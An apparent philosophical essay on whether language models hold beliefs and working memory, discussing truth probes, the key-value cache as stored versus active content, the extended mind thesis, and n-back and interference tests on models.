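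These were small models by current standards. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found a more striking effect in Gemma 3 27B. They trained a probe on yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, each paired with both answers. Let $\phi(q,a)$ be the probe's score for how factual answer $a$ to question $q$ is, with $a^+$ the right answer and $a^-$ the wrong one. Their measure is the margin

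$$M = \sum_q \left[\phi(q,a^+) - \phi(q,a^-)\right],$$

which is positive when the right answers score higher overall. They told the model that it was opposite day and showed it two wrong answers as examples. The margin became negative. A probe that flips like this may only have found which answer the conversation calls for, so they trained a new one that had to pick out the factual answers on opposite day as well.

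The new probe's readings also flipped, but only on the topic of the conversation. After Gemma read a transcript about chakras in which the model ends up claiming to be a god, the probe scored wrong answers about chakras as more factual than right ones. Gemma's accuracy on those questions fell from 77.8% to zero, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%. Gemma had not written the model's side of that transcript, but a conversation about consciousness that it did write changed the readings much as a pre-written one had. Science fiction, such as a story about a civilisation inside the sun, had much less effect.

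A person who comes to believe in chakras also starts to count different answers as true, so one flip in the readings is not evidence against belief. Another experiment is harder to reconcile with belief. When the transcript was a debate between two copies of a model over whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth as the speakers took turns, but people don't change their beliefs at every turn of a debate. Lampinen and colleagues therefore think the model is playing a role, which seems the better explanation. However, they took their readings after the answer was already in the text, so the readings don't show what caused the answers. The experiment also doesn't rule out some other direction that stays fixed throughout. The direction they did find fails the uniformity criterion, because its meaning depends on the topic and on what has been said so far.

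*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) suggests why a model would learn such a direction. In training text, true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near false ones, so a model can predict better by tracking how reliable a text has been. In Llama 3 8B, placing two false sentences before a statement about the language someone speaks made the correct language less likely, and altering the activations along the truth direction tended to make it more likely again. A direction learned for this purpose would track what the current text is likely to assert, which often but not always matches what is true.

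Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured the change layer by layer in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They told each model to support or refute a statement, with and without a relevant passage in the prompt. Subtracting the activations for the false response from those for the true one gave a "truth vector" for each condition, $v_c$ with the passage and $v_n$ without it, and the angle between them is given by

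$$\cos\theta = \frac{v_c \cdot v_n}{\lVert v_c\rVert\,\lVert v_n\rVert}.$$

The two vectors were almost perpendicular in the early layers. The angle between them narrowed in the middle layers, but they never pointed in quite the same direction. Passages that contradicted what the model had learned changed the angle more than passages that agreed with it.

It is less clear that the angle concerns truth. The two responses to any one statement differ because the model has instructions to support it in one case and refute it in the other. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" for that statement would reverse both vectors but leave the angle between them unchanged. The experiment may therefore measure how a passage affects the side a model has been told to take, which is closer to acceptance than to belief.

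### One judgment among thousands of activations

The woman at the zoo made one judgment, but an 80-layer model writing a 100-token answer produces a vector at every layer for every token, or 8,000 in all. It isn't obvious which of these, if any, would be the judgment.

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, don't choose one. They define beliefs as representations of concepts that arise in a model's activations in response to an input. If a prompt attributes to the BBC the claim that New York is France's capital, and then asks what the capital is, a model may have both Paris and New York active. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues treat these as competing beliefs. To measure the strength of each, they copy every vector from the model's written reasoning, one at a time, into separate runs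 on the neutral prompt "Sure, I'll tell you about x", in place of the "x". If the model then writes about Paris, that vector scores 1 for Paris, and otherwise 0. The dominance of a belief $b$ is the average score over all $n$ tokens and $L$ layers:

$$D(b) = \frac{1}{nL}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \psi(h_i^\ell, b),$$

where $h_i^\ell$ is the vector for token $i$ at layer $\ell$ and $\psi$ is its score. If 2,000 of the 8,000 vectors yielded "Paris" and 1,200 yielded "New York", their dominance would be 0.25 and 0.15.

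In Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, the dominance of one representation over the other changed with the reliability of the source cited in the prompt and with instructions to trust the user or the model's own knowledge. It also predicted the final answer. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues could steer the answer 66.7% to 85.4% of the time by amplifying one of the two representations.

This is good evidence that rival answers compete inside a model and that the stronger one tends to win. But calling these answers "beliefs" is generous. A vector can yield "New York" because the model is explaining that New York is not the capital. Averaging over the whole answer gives little weight to a passing mention, but a long refutation could still score highly. A detective with two suspects has not yet judged either guilty, so it might be better to call Paris and New York candidates and keep "judgment" for the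 outcome. The definition also leaves no room for standing belief, since nothing counts as a belief until an input produces it.

Competing candidates are at least answers to the same question. Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) show in *Stories in Space* that a model can also have information active on several questions that nobody has asked. They gave a model stories and asked it after each sentence to rate how happy, sad or frightening the story was so far, from 0 to 10. Then they ran the stories again without the questions. Linear probes could predict the ratings for all six emotions from the activations at the end of each sentence. Adding the corresponding directions to the activations shifted the ratings.

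A single vector can hold the basis for six ratings at once. Similarly, someone absorbed in a sad story is ready to call it sad before they have had that thought. The probes may therefore be detecting something closer to a disposition to judge than to a judgment, even though it is in the activations. This complicates the proposal that dispositions belong in the weights and occurrent states in the activations, because the activations here seem to contain some of each.

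Human and machine states also differ in how they last. Once the model has computed a vector, the vector doesn't change, though the model can use the keys and values saved from it when processing later tokens. If "Austin" stays active while a model writes twenty tokens, the model has computed twenty new sets of activations with similar content. This difference is probably less important than it looks, since a one-second human thought also consists of many shorter events in the brain. But it is a reason to look for a judgment in a pattern that persists across tokens, as with the dominance measure, instead of in one vector.

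### Judgment without consciousness

Crane holds that a judgment is a conscious event. If he is right, none of these experiments can show that a model makes one. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues come closest to addressing consciousness, because they chose their tests to fit one item on a published list of its indicators. That indicator requires a system to monitor its own beliefs and update them accordingly. After seeing examples labelled with the dominance of their beliefs, the models could often predict it in new cases well above chance. But Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues say they are testing a single indicator, not whether models are conscious.

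Velmans's example of a diner who notices at once that something is wrong when the bill comes before the menu suggests that knowledge can be active without being conscious. This is not puzzling if occurrent states are active states, as Bartlett proposes. In *Functionalism and the Problem of Occurrent States*, he argues that occurrent states are "processive", meaning roughly that they consist in something going on. A vector of activations is a fixed list of numbers, so despite its name it would not qualify. The better candidate would be the computation that produces one vector from another, such as the whole process that leads from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". Bartlett also argues that functionalists can accommodate processive states only if they stop defining mental states by purely abstract causal roles. If so, two machines running the same model on different hardware might not be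 in the same occurrent states.

One could instead call a state occurrent when it is interacting with other states, or with input and output, regardless of what is going on inside it. Interventions test for this fairly directly. "Texas" counts as occurrent because replacing it with "California" changed the answer to "Sacramento", but information that a probe can read and the model never uses does not. This definition suits language models better than Bartlett's, and applying it doesn't require settling whether they are conscious. But a state can be occurrent in this sense without being a belief. A supposition interacts with other states while someone reasons from it, and so does the "blue" in the value slot when the model reports what Anna thinks, even though the model doesn't believe that the cup is blue.

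## Whether text in the context window is active or stored

A fact in the context window can behave like a standing belief, staying available while having almost no effect on what the model is writing. Suppose that page 1 of a prompt says the budget meeting has moved to Thursday, thirty pages of recipes follow, and the model is now halfway through a sentence about leek soup. The meeting has no bearing on that sentence, yet if the user next asks which day the meeting is, the model can answer "Thursday". This counts against treating the context as a model's working memory, because everything in a long prompt should then be active at once.

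### How attention finds the meeting

In the informal account of *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026), a token's query represents the information it needs, its key represents what it can offer to other tokens, and its value is the content it passes on. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, combine them as follows:

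$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V.$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. For a single new token with query $q$, the output is

$$\sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \alpha_i=\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_j \exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}.$$

The program computes the score $q\cdot k_i$ by multiplying the query and the key entry by entry and adding the results, so the score is high when the two match. It then divides by $\sqrt{d_k}$ because longer lists would otherwise produce larger scores, which hinder training. Softmax turns the scores into shares $\alpha_i$ that add up to 1.

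Suppose the context has 10,000 tokens. While the model writes about soup, "Thursday" gets a score of −2 and every other token gets 0, so "Thursday" receives about 0.001% of the attention. When the user asks about the meeting, the new query matches the key for "Thursday" and its score rises to 12. The other scores stay at 0, so its share rises to 94%. Only the query has changed, and the key and value for "Thursday" are the same in both cases.

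These scores are invented and cover only one attention head. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 80 layers with 64 attention heads each for Meta's 70-billion-weight version. That makes 5,120 sets of shares for every new token, and some heads may give the meeting a larger share than others do.

### A standing belief for one session

A token that receives almost no attention has almost no effect on the output. So the meeting need not be active throughout, even though the model compares every new query with every key and softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. If a researcher replaced the cached key and value for "Thursday" with those for "Friday" during the soup sentence, that sentence would presumably come out the same. The same replacement during the answer could well change the answer. If a state is occurrent when it is interacting with other states, "Thursday" is dormant during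 the soup sentence and occurrent during the answer.

The cached fact is actually a better example of a dormant item than anything in the weights. As O'Brien and Opie pointed out, a network's weights contribute to its response to every input, whereas a cached token can be very nearly idle. It is also easier to remove. Nobody needs to solve an equation to delete a sentence from the context and run the model again. (Deleting only the cached entries for that sentence may not be enough, because later tokens could draw on them when the model processed those tokens, and so may carry traces of the meeting.)

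Engineers who want to shrink the cache have to deal with these idle entries. In *The risk of KV cache compression*, Haverbeck, Posada-Moreno and colleagues (2026) observe that a token that gets little attention from one query may be essential to another. They prove that once attention can pick out single tokens sharply, no method that lacks information about future queries can guarantee generally better results than keeping a random sample. So low attention to the meeting during the soup sentence is poor evidence that the model can do without it.

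The context has a stored side and an active side. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (Lin, Pao and colleagues, 2026) compares the key-value cache to a processor's cache and the context window to a computer's main memory, both of which store data.

Now suppose the user asks whether the meeting falls at the weekend. The context supplies "Thursday", and the weights supply the fact that Thursday is a weekday. Neither would be enough alone. Two sessions with the same weights will also answer differently if one prompt says Thursday and the other says Tuesday. What a model stands ready to say during a session therefore depends on the weights and the context together, and both belong to the session's standing base. (Whether the model believes what the prompt says about the meeting is a further question.)

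### Hazy recollection and working memory

In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, Karpathy distinguished weights from context differently. He called the knowledge in the weights a "hazy recollection" of the training documents, like someone's memory of a book they read a year ago. He compared the cache to working memory, because the network can directly access everything in the context window. For example, he said, a model asked about a book by the biochemist Nick Lane will often be roughly right from memory, but it does much better with the full chapter in its context.

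Patel had just offered some figures for Llama 3 70B. In his estimate, the weights hold 0.07 bits for each token of training text, while the cache grows by 320 kilobytes for each token of context, a difference of 35 million times. Both figures are easy to reproduce. The model has 70 billion weights, and each normally takes up 16 bits. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) gives the same size for the training text as Patel, about 15 trillion tokens. Dividing one by the other gives

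$$\frac{70\times 10^{9}\times 16\ \text{bits}}{15\times 10^{12}\ \text{tokens}}\approx 0.075\ \text{bits per token}.$$

For the cache, each of the 80 layers saves a key and a value for each of 8 key-value heads. (The 64 attention heads share these 8 sets, a design that Meta chose partly to keep the cache small.) Each key or value has 128 entries, and each entry takes two bytes:

$$2\times 80\times 8\times 128\times 2\ \text{bytes}=327{,}680\ \text{bytes},$$

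which is 320 kilobytes, or about 2.6 million bits.

But the amount of space a store takes up is a poor guide to how much information it holds. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found this for weights in *How much do language models memorize?*, which reports on hundreds of small models they trained. They trained some on random strings of tokens, which contain no patterns to generalise from, so those models could retain information only by memorising it. The amount retained levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the storage from 16 to 32 bits per weight raised the average amount retained only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. If 3.6 bits per weight also holds for Llama 3 70B, which is far larger than any model they trained, its weights can hold about 0.017 bits per training token.

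"Hazy" is a fair description of what Llama's weights retain of the training text. A good language model can compress ordinary English to roughly four bits per token. At that rate, Llama's weights could keep less than half a percent of the training text word for word, even if they did nothing else.

The storage figure for the cache is much more misleading. Since the program can rebuild the cache from the tokens, the cache can't contain more information about the input than they do. A token is one choice from a vocabulary of about 128,000, and

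$$\log_2 128{,}000\approx 17\ \text{bits}.$$

Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, tested this by removing the cache from six models with up to 4 billion weights and recomputing everything at each step. When the models always chose the most likely token, they produced exactly the same text as they had with the cache. Ordinary prose needs fewer than 17 bits per token because the next token is partly predictable. Magarshak (2026), in *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries*, puts the limit for fluent English at 3.3 to 4.3 bits per token on average.

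| Llama 3 70B | Weights, per training token | Cache, per context token | Cache compared with weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Space taken up | 0.075 bits | 2.6 million bits | 35 million times |
| Information about the text | About 0.017 bits | At most 17 bits | At most about 1,000 times |

For ordinary English, the second ratio falls to between 200 and 250. Karpathy is still right that the context preserves far more detail per token than the weights do, but the difference is far smaller than a factor of 35 million.

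The cache doesn't lose the details, either. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that different prompts lead to different final activations for practically any weights that training could produce. They also recover the exact prompt from the activations at one layer. Starting with the first token, their program tries candidates from the vocabulary until one reproduces the observed activations, then moves on to the next token.

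*KV-PRM* (2026), which uses a model's cache to check its reasoning, argues that the cache carries richer information than the written text. This is compatible with Qasim and colleagues' claim because the two claims concern different readers. Someone with both the text and the weights can recompute the cache and learns nothing new from it, while someone with only the text lacks whatever the weights contributed, such as the associations that early layers add to "Beats Music".

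A cache also saves the work of computing those associations again. It is a bit like a page of worked answers. Everything on the page follows from the questions and the rules of arithmetic, but looking up an answer is much quicker than working it out. This is a difference in access, the part of Karpathy's comparison that the bit counts don't address.

### Reading a book or remembering it

*Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (Fu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) reports a test similar to Karpathy's example on 25 famous books, from the *Iliad* to *Mrs. Dalloway*. Two models from 2025, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, summarised each plot both from the title and author alone and from the full text with the title and author removed. When given the full text, they were also told to ignore anything they already knew about the book.

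Each model wrote five summaries of each kind. Both models then judged which summary was more complete in each of the 25 pairings for a book. Scores range from −25, where the summary from the text won every time, to +25, where the summary from memory did.

On average, summaries from the text were rated better than those from memory for every combination of writer and judge, and many books scored below −20. But Gemini's summaries of *Hamlet* and *The Divine Comedy* scored between 19 and 25, so they were almost always better from memory, although GPT-4.1's were not. Summaries from memory also did better in most combinations for *Ulysses*, and in some for *The Count of Monte Cristo*, which has nearly half a million words. Fu and colleagues suggest that models neglect the middle of a book that long. They also found that some of Gemini's text-based summaries of *The Divine Comedy* were unfinished.

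This is a hard test for the idea of a hazy recollection, because the model was presumably trained on many summaries and study guides for *Hamlet* as well as the play. If it remembers the plot well, it may be drawing on those summaries. Nick Lane's book is probably a fairer example. The judges also rated completeness, not accuracy, so a long summary with invented episodes might look complete to them. However, Fu and colleagues read samples for the four exceptional books and generally agreed with the judges.

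The exceptions are more informative about the context. Gemini did worse with the text of *Hamlet* in its context than with its weights alone, though it still had those weights and so can't have lacked information. The instruction to ignore prior knowledge may have hurt its performance. Otherwise, this looks like the gap between storage and recall that Calderon and colleagues measured in the weights, but for material in the context. "Directly accessible" seems right for a specific question about one chapter, but less apt for a whole novel, which no human reader could hold in working memory anyway.

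### Fast weights

Researchers called a store of this kind "fast weights" long before chatbots. In *Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past* (2016), Ba, Hinton and colleagues wanted to give neural networks a third kind of memory that would change much faster than ordinary weights and hold much more than the activations. Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a version in 1991. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) describes his version, in which one network with slow, trained weights writes temporary associations into the fast weights of another.

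In the 2016 version, the network has a matrix $A$ of fast weights. After each step $t$, it lets the old contents fade a little and adds a trace of its current activations $h(t)$:

$$A(t)=\lambda A(t-1)+\eta\,h(t)h(t)^\top.$$

Ba and colleagues generally set the decay rate $\lambda$ to 0.95 and the learning rate $\eta$ to 0.5. Multiplying the matrix by some later activations $h$ gives

$$A(t)h=\eta\sum_{\tau\le t}\lambda^{t-\tau}\,h(\tau)\,\big[h(\tau)\cdot h\big].$$

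The network retrieves each past state in proportion to how well it matches the present one, with older states weighted less. This is a form of attention to the past, although the network has stored no separate copies of its earlier states.

To test it, they had networks read strings such as "c9k8j3f1" and then give the digit that followed one of the letters. With 20 units, the network with fast weights was wrong 1.8% of the time, compared with 60.8% for a standard network of the same size. With 100 units, neither made any errors, so fast weights helped most when the activations could store little.

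The link to transformers is close. A simplified kind, the linear transformer, leaves out the softmax. As *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) explains, such a model can add each new key and value to one fixed matrix,

$$W_t=W_{t-1}+v_tk_t^\top,$$

and read from it by computing $W_tq$. An ordinary transformer saves every key and value separately instead. In their primer *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025), Irie and Gershman count these saved keys and values as the transformer's short-term memory, and note that it grows with the length of the text. A fixed matrix doesn't grow, but its contents have to share the same numbers and can crowd each other out.

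Even in an ordinary transformer, the cached keys and values work rather like weights. If the keys are the rows of $K$ and the values are the columns of $V$, attention for one token with query $q$ computes $V\,\mathrm{softmax}(Kq)$, leaving out the scaling. This has almost the same form as the feed-forward block's $W_2f(W_1x)$. The keys and values are first computed as activations, but for every later token they function as the two weight matrices do in that block. So "Thursday" can be stored even though it is in the activations.

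Fast weights fade, so in that respect they fit the brain better than the cache does. With a decay rate of 0.95, less than 1% of a trace remains after 100 steps, while a cached key stays exact. Ba and colleagues also point out that working memory lasts from a tenth of a second to minutes. That is too long for neural activity unless something sustains it, and too short for lasting changes to the connections between neurons. They cite evidence that the brain holds much of this information in temporary changes to those connections, which would mean that some of what people have "in mind" is also stored.

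### Long-term working memory

K. Anders Ericsson and Walter Kintsch arrived at a similar idea in 1995 by studying people. A reader halfway through a novel and a chess master in the middle of a game can both quickly use far more than four chunks of information. Ericsson and Kintsch proposed that practised people store this information in long-term memory as they go, and keep only the cues for retrieving it in working memory. They called this long-term working memory. It explains why a reader can stop to do something unrelated and then resume, slowly at first, with little loss of understanding.

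The meeting example fits this theory well. Page 1 is in a large store, the soup is the interruption, and the query the model computes from the user's question is the retrieval cue. The theory also makes sense of the *Hamlet* result, because stored material is hard to use without a good cue.

The comparison with long-term working memory is weaker on how material gets stored and how long it lasts. In people, long-term working memory depends on years of practice with one kind of material, so a chess master remembers positions from real games far better than random arrangements of pieces. A transformer saves keys and values for a random string just as faithfully as for an ordinary sentence, although it may be worse at using them. What a person stores this way is in long-term memory and may last for years, whereas the transformer's cache of keys and values is normally deleted when the session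 ends.

### Otto's notebook

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, discuss a lasting store outside the head. Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that it is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum, reads "53rd Street", and walks there too. Even before she thought about the address, Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry does for him what memory does for her.

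The argument is specifically about standing belief. In Brie Gertler's reconstruction, the first premise is that Otto's records play the same part in explaining his behaviour and occurrent states as standing beliefs in his brain would. Another premise is that whatever plays the part of a mental state is one, so the records are mental states of Otto's. *Two versions of the extended mind thesis* also distinguishes a version of the claim that applies only to standing states. Someone who doubts that a notebook is ever part of a mind can still ask how far text in a context plays the part of standing belief for a model.

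Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case so clear:

1. He rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
2. The information is available without difficulty.
3. He automatically endorses what he reads there.
4. He consciously endorsed it in the past, and it is there because he did.

They are unsure that belief requires the fourth.

Within a session, the context meets the first criterion better than the notebook does, because Otto has to decide to look something up, while the model automatically compares each new query with the whole context. Over a longer period, the context meets it much less well. Clark and Chalmers say that we would be much less likely to credit Otto with a standing belief if he were consulting a guidebook as a one-off, and every prompt is a one-off input to the weights. So if anything has a standing belief about the meeting, it is the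 model in that session, and the belief ends when the session does.

Some text in the context window is easier for a model to retrieve than other text. "Thursday" is easy to find when someone asks about it, but a detail in the middle of *The Count of Monte Cristo* may not be. Clark and Chalmers consider Lucy, a friend of Inga's whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her mind. They say that she clearly believes what she can still retrieve, but that we might hesitate to say so if she had to struggle for it with mixed results. By that standard, some claims in a context could count as standing beliefs while others are doubtful cases, depending on how well the model can retrieve them.

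The comparison is weakest on the third and fourth features. Otto wrote his own notebook and trusts it, but most of a model's context comes from other people, and it may contain jokes, lies, fiction and the opinions of someone like Anna, who thinks the red cup is blue. A model can retrieve "blue" without treating it as the cup's real color.

The third condition may be too strict even for people. *The Inga-Otto Thought Experiment* describes Dotto, who never trusts the names that come to mind when he sees people's faces, although they are always right. His memory for names still seems to be part of his mind. But this case shows at most that a memory store can belong to someone who doesn't trust it. It is much less clear that Dotto believes the woman in front of him is called Susan when he won't rely on the name.

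Clark and Chalmers also ask, without answering, whether someone believes the contents of a page before reading it. This question hardly arises for a language model, because it normally processes the whole prompt, and in that sense reads the page, before it writes a word. It is unclear whether the model accepts what the page says.

Text that the model wrote comes closer to Otto's entries. If the model has worked out that the agenda must go out on Wednesday and written this down, the sentence is in the context because the model reached that conclusion. This doesn't settle whether it consciously endorsed the conclusion. A file of notes that an agent keeps and loads into its context at the start of every session is closer still, because it also outlasts the session. By the 1998 argument, such a file could hold some of the agent's standing beliefs. Chalmers's more recent remark, which places dispositional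 attitudes in the weights, would need an addition to cover beliefs held in a file.

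## Working-memory tests on language models

Language models have had mixed results on psychologists' tests of working memory. Some do extremely well, as one would expect given that a model's context can hold a whole novel, while a person can keep only a few unconnected items in mind. Some have made errors that look very much like people's, and others fail at things most children can do, such as thinking of a secret word and sticking to it. The results seem to conflict mainly because researchers use "working memory" for three different abilities: fitting text into the context window, combining several pieces of information at once, and holding content that nobody has written down.

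### Fitting, combining and holding

In *United Minds or Isolated Agents?*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) define working memory as a limited capacity to hold and combine information. They reject the size of the context window as a measure of it, because this capacity can run out long before the window is full. A short puzzle in which every condition depends on the others demands much more working memory than a list of 100 countries and their capitals, since a model can recall each capital separately.

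They looked for signs of this load in Mistral 7B, a small model, using arithmetic problems of four levels of difficulty but similar length. From the share of attention $a_i$ that each token received, they calculated the entropy

$$H=-\sum_i a_i\log a_i,$$

which is higher the more evenly the model spreads its attention. It averaged 4.44 for the easiest problems and 6.10 for the hardest. If the logarithm is natural, a model would get 4.44 by attending equally to about 85 tokens, and 6.10 by attending equally to about 446. Harder problems do seem to draw on more of the text, but nothing in this measure shows where the model's capacity runs out. Shang and colleagues themselves treat the comparison with people as functional, not as a claim about mechanism.

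*Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* similarly distinguishes maintaining information from manipulating it. The context window maintains the items, but they can still interfere with each other when a model has to manipulate them.

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025) define working-memory tests more strictly in *Language Models Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*. They argue that a test in which the model can look back at the text examines its use of the context window, and that a test of working memory must involve something the text doesn't contain.

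### Letters two places back

In the n-back task, a person sees letters one at a time and says whether each matches the letter $n$ places earlier. In 2-back, the third letter of "k, t, k" is a match. People's performance typically drops sharply by 3-back.

Gong, Wan and Wang (2024), in *Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT*, gave the $n$-back task to GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, using 50 sequences of 24 letters for each $n$. They measured performance by $d'$, the distance between responses to matches and non-matches in units of their spread, which is zero at chance. They defined a model's capacity as the $n$ at which $d'$ falls to about 1. GPT-3.5 reached this point at 3-back, roughly as people do, and they suggested that the underlying mechanisms might be partly similar. GPT-4 did far better, but the cost kept them from testing it beyond 3-back.

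Part of this result may be explained by the models doing the wrong task. In *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, Hu and Lewis (2024) had models write out the two letters they were comparing. On 2-back, Qwen 1.5 14B named the right earlier letter only 9% of the time, because it consistently did 1-back instead. Gemma 2 27B started with the right task but drifted towards 1-back about halfway through, and the more 1-back answers it had in its context, the more it gave. A person who made these errors would seem to have misunderstood the instructions. Llama 3.1 70B got 99% on 2-back and 93% on 3-back, and after worked examples of easier versions, it still named the right letter 72% of the time on 10-back.

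So the apparent limit of three arose partly because an older model followed instructions poorly. But performance still declines when models do the right task, and this needs explaining, since every letter remains in the context.

### The same curve from different causes

Attention gives each token a mixture of information from earlier tokens, so a model can have text in its context and still have trouble using it. The model might attend to the wrong letter, or it might attend to the right one while information from other letters also affects its decision.

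Gong (2026), in *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, tested both explanations on 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. The prompt always showed the right answers to earlier letters, so mistakes couldn't build up as they had for Gemma. Median $d'$ still fell from 2.57 on 1-back to 0.91 on 4-back. As with people, errors were concentrated on lures, letters that match the current one but at a nearby, wrong distance. On 2-back, models called 79% of lures next to the target a match, compared with 4% of other non-matches. Xiong, Ji-An and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like Working Memory Interference in Large Language Models*, had already found errors biased towards recent letters, but imprecise attention would produce much the same bias.

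Gong therefore checked where the models attended when they made mistakes. When a model missed a real match, its most important attention heads had still attended to the right letter 84% of the time on 2-back and more than 90% of the time on 3-back and 4-back. When a model mistook a lure for a match, it had usually attended to the lure. Yet a probe could tell from the activations that the matching letter was in the wrong place, even for 95% of the 2-back lures that the model had mistaken for matches, so the activations contained information that the model's answers made little use of.

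Interventions pointed the same way. Making the attention of the main heads more selective raised $d'$ by a median of only 0.05. Removing half of what identified the other letters, while leaving the target alone, raised it by 0.60. For Qwen2.5 14B on 3-back, it rose from 1.60 to 3.38. (This isn't a practical remedy, because the researcher has to know which letter is the target.)

A simple model of the decision shows why removing the other letters helps. If an intervention removes a fraction $\alpha$ of their content, then

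$$d'(\alpha)=\frac{S+(1-\alpha)\beta}{\sqrt{(1-\alpha)^2\sigma_D^2+\sigma_z^2}}.$$

Here $S$ is the true signal, $\beta$ is the bias from the other letters (negative when lures make non-matches look like matches), $\sigma_D^2$ is the variance they add, and $\sigma_z^2$ is the remaining noise. With invented values of $S=3$, $\beta=-1$, $\sigma_D^2=3$ and $\sigma_z^2=1$, $d'$ is 1. Halving the interference raises it to about 1.9. Sharpening one attention head removes only the interference that comes through that head.

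This result resembles a leading family of theories about people, on which items remain available but compete when someone tries to use them. But similar errors are not good evidence that brains and transformers work alike, because even two transformers can show a similar decline for different reasons. Gong also trained single-layer transformers, whose performance declined as $n$ increased. With only one layer, they could not compare two letters directly and could detect a match only through changes in where their attention went. With a second layer and a running vector for each token, the decline disappeared.

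### Old values that get in the way

Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, adapted a test of proactive interference, in which earlier learning disrupts memory for something newer. The models read a stream of updates such as "visual art: Braque; tools: plunger; visual art: Pollock" and then had to give the last value of each category. The stream covered 46 categories, with 3 to 400 updates each.

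Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of updates, so each doubling lowered it by about the same amount. Most wrong answers were earlier values of the same category, but at very high loads models began to name words that had never appeared. Larger models stayed accurate through more updates, but the length of the context window made no significant difference. In a further test, Wang and Sun kept the text the same length and changed only how many categories the model had to track and report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect with two categories and below 5% with all 46, so the drop was clearly not caused by the text being too long for the window.

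Competition for attention could explain Wang and Sun's curve, though their evidence is behavioural and doesn't show how the models distributed attention. Suppose that the last "visual art" entry has a score 3 points above every earlier one, and that attention goes only to these entries. With two earlier entries, the last one gets about 91% of the attention, but with 399 it gets about 5%. Getting back to 91% would take a lead of about 8.3 points, because the required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of earlier entries. A similar account of n-back seemed to fit just as well until Gong examined the attention heads.

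Telling the models to forget earlier values hardly helped, and their errors clustered around the point where the instruction appeared. A fake exchange in which the model seemed to have already answered an earlier set of questions worked much better. With it, Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well after 150 updates as it normally did after 30 to 45. Written reasoning helped in only one of four comparisons. (The experiments ended in May 2025, so the scores don't describe current models.)

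People differ from language models in at least two respects. In earlier experiments that Wang and Sun cite, human accuracy levelled off as old values accumulated, apparently because people actively discard outdated associations. People also typically lose old associations more readily than new ones. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (2026) reports the reverse for transformers, in which old values disrupt new ones more than new values disrupt old ones. It also finds that the number of parameters doesn't predict resistance to proactive interference, which conflicts with Wang and Sun's result. The word "interference" may fit both people and models, but it describes a type of error that could have several causes.

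### Giving a model a human memory

Newer models do so well on ordinary memory tests that researchers who want them to imitate people have to lower their performance. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The tasks included n-back up to 3-back, recalling a story and finding routes on a memorised map. With ordinary prompts, the models scored close to the maximum on every task. People could repeat an average of 6.88 digits, while every model could repeat twenty.

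This doesn't contradict the proactive-interference results, because the loads were far smaller, but it shows that not all transformers have a limit of about three. Not every model scores highly, however. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) includes a spatial memory test with images. On its easy level, Gemini 3 Pro scored 1.00 and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.01. Scores on this test also depend on how well the model reads images, so a low score isn't necessarily a memory failure.

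Wang and colleagues wanted simulated users who forget as real ones do. To measure how human a model's scores were, they rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and calculated

$$1-\int \left|F_{\text{people}}(t)-F_{\text{model}}(t)\right|dt,$$

where $F(t)$ is the share of scores at or below $t$. If every person recalled 7 digits out of 20 and the model always recalled 20, the result would be 0.35. Asking models to behave like people with limited memories mostly made little difference. What worked better was a program that let the model read the material, save at most four labelled notes, and answer from the notes alone. For Qwen3 8B, this raised the measure for digit recall by 0.61.

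The models' errors still differed from people's. After getting one digit wrong, people also got the next one wrong 71% of the time. For models with four notes the figure was 94%, since they often lost the end of the list. For models that had only a prompt about human limits it was 56%, since they often repeated the whole list with one or two digits changed. Wang and colleagues built the four-note mechanism, so it doesn't have to be inferred from the scores. Its hard limit of four text notes produced fairly human scores, but it isn't much like any theory of human memory, including Cowan's, in which the focus of attention also holds about four chunks.

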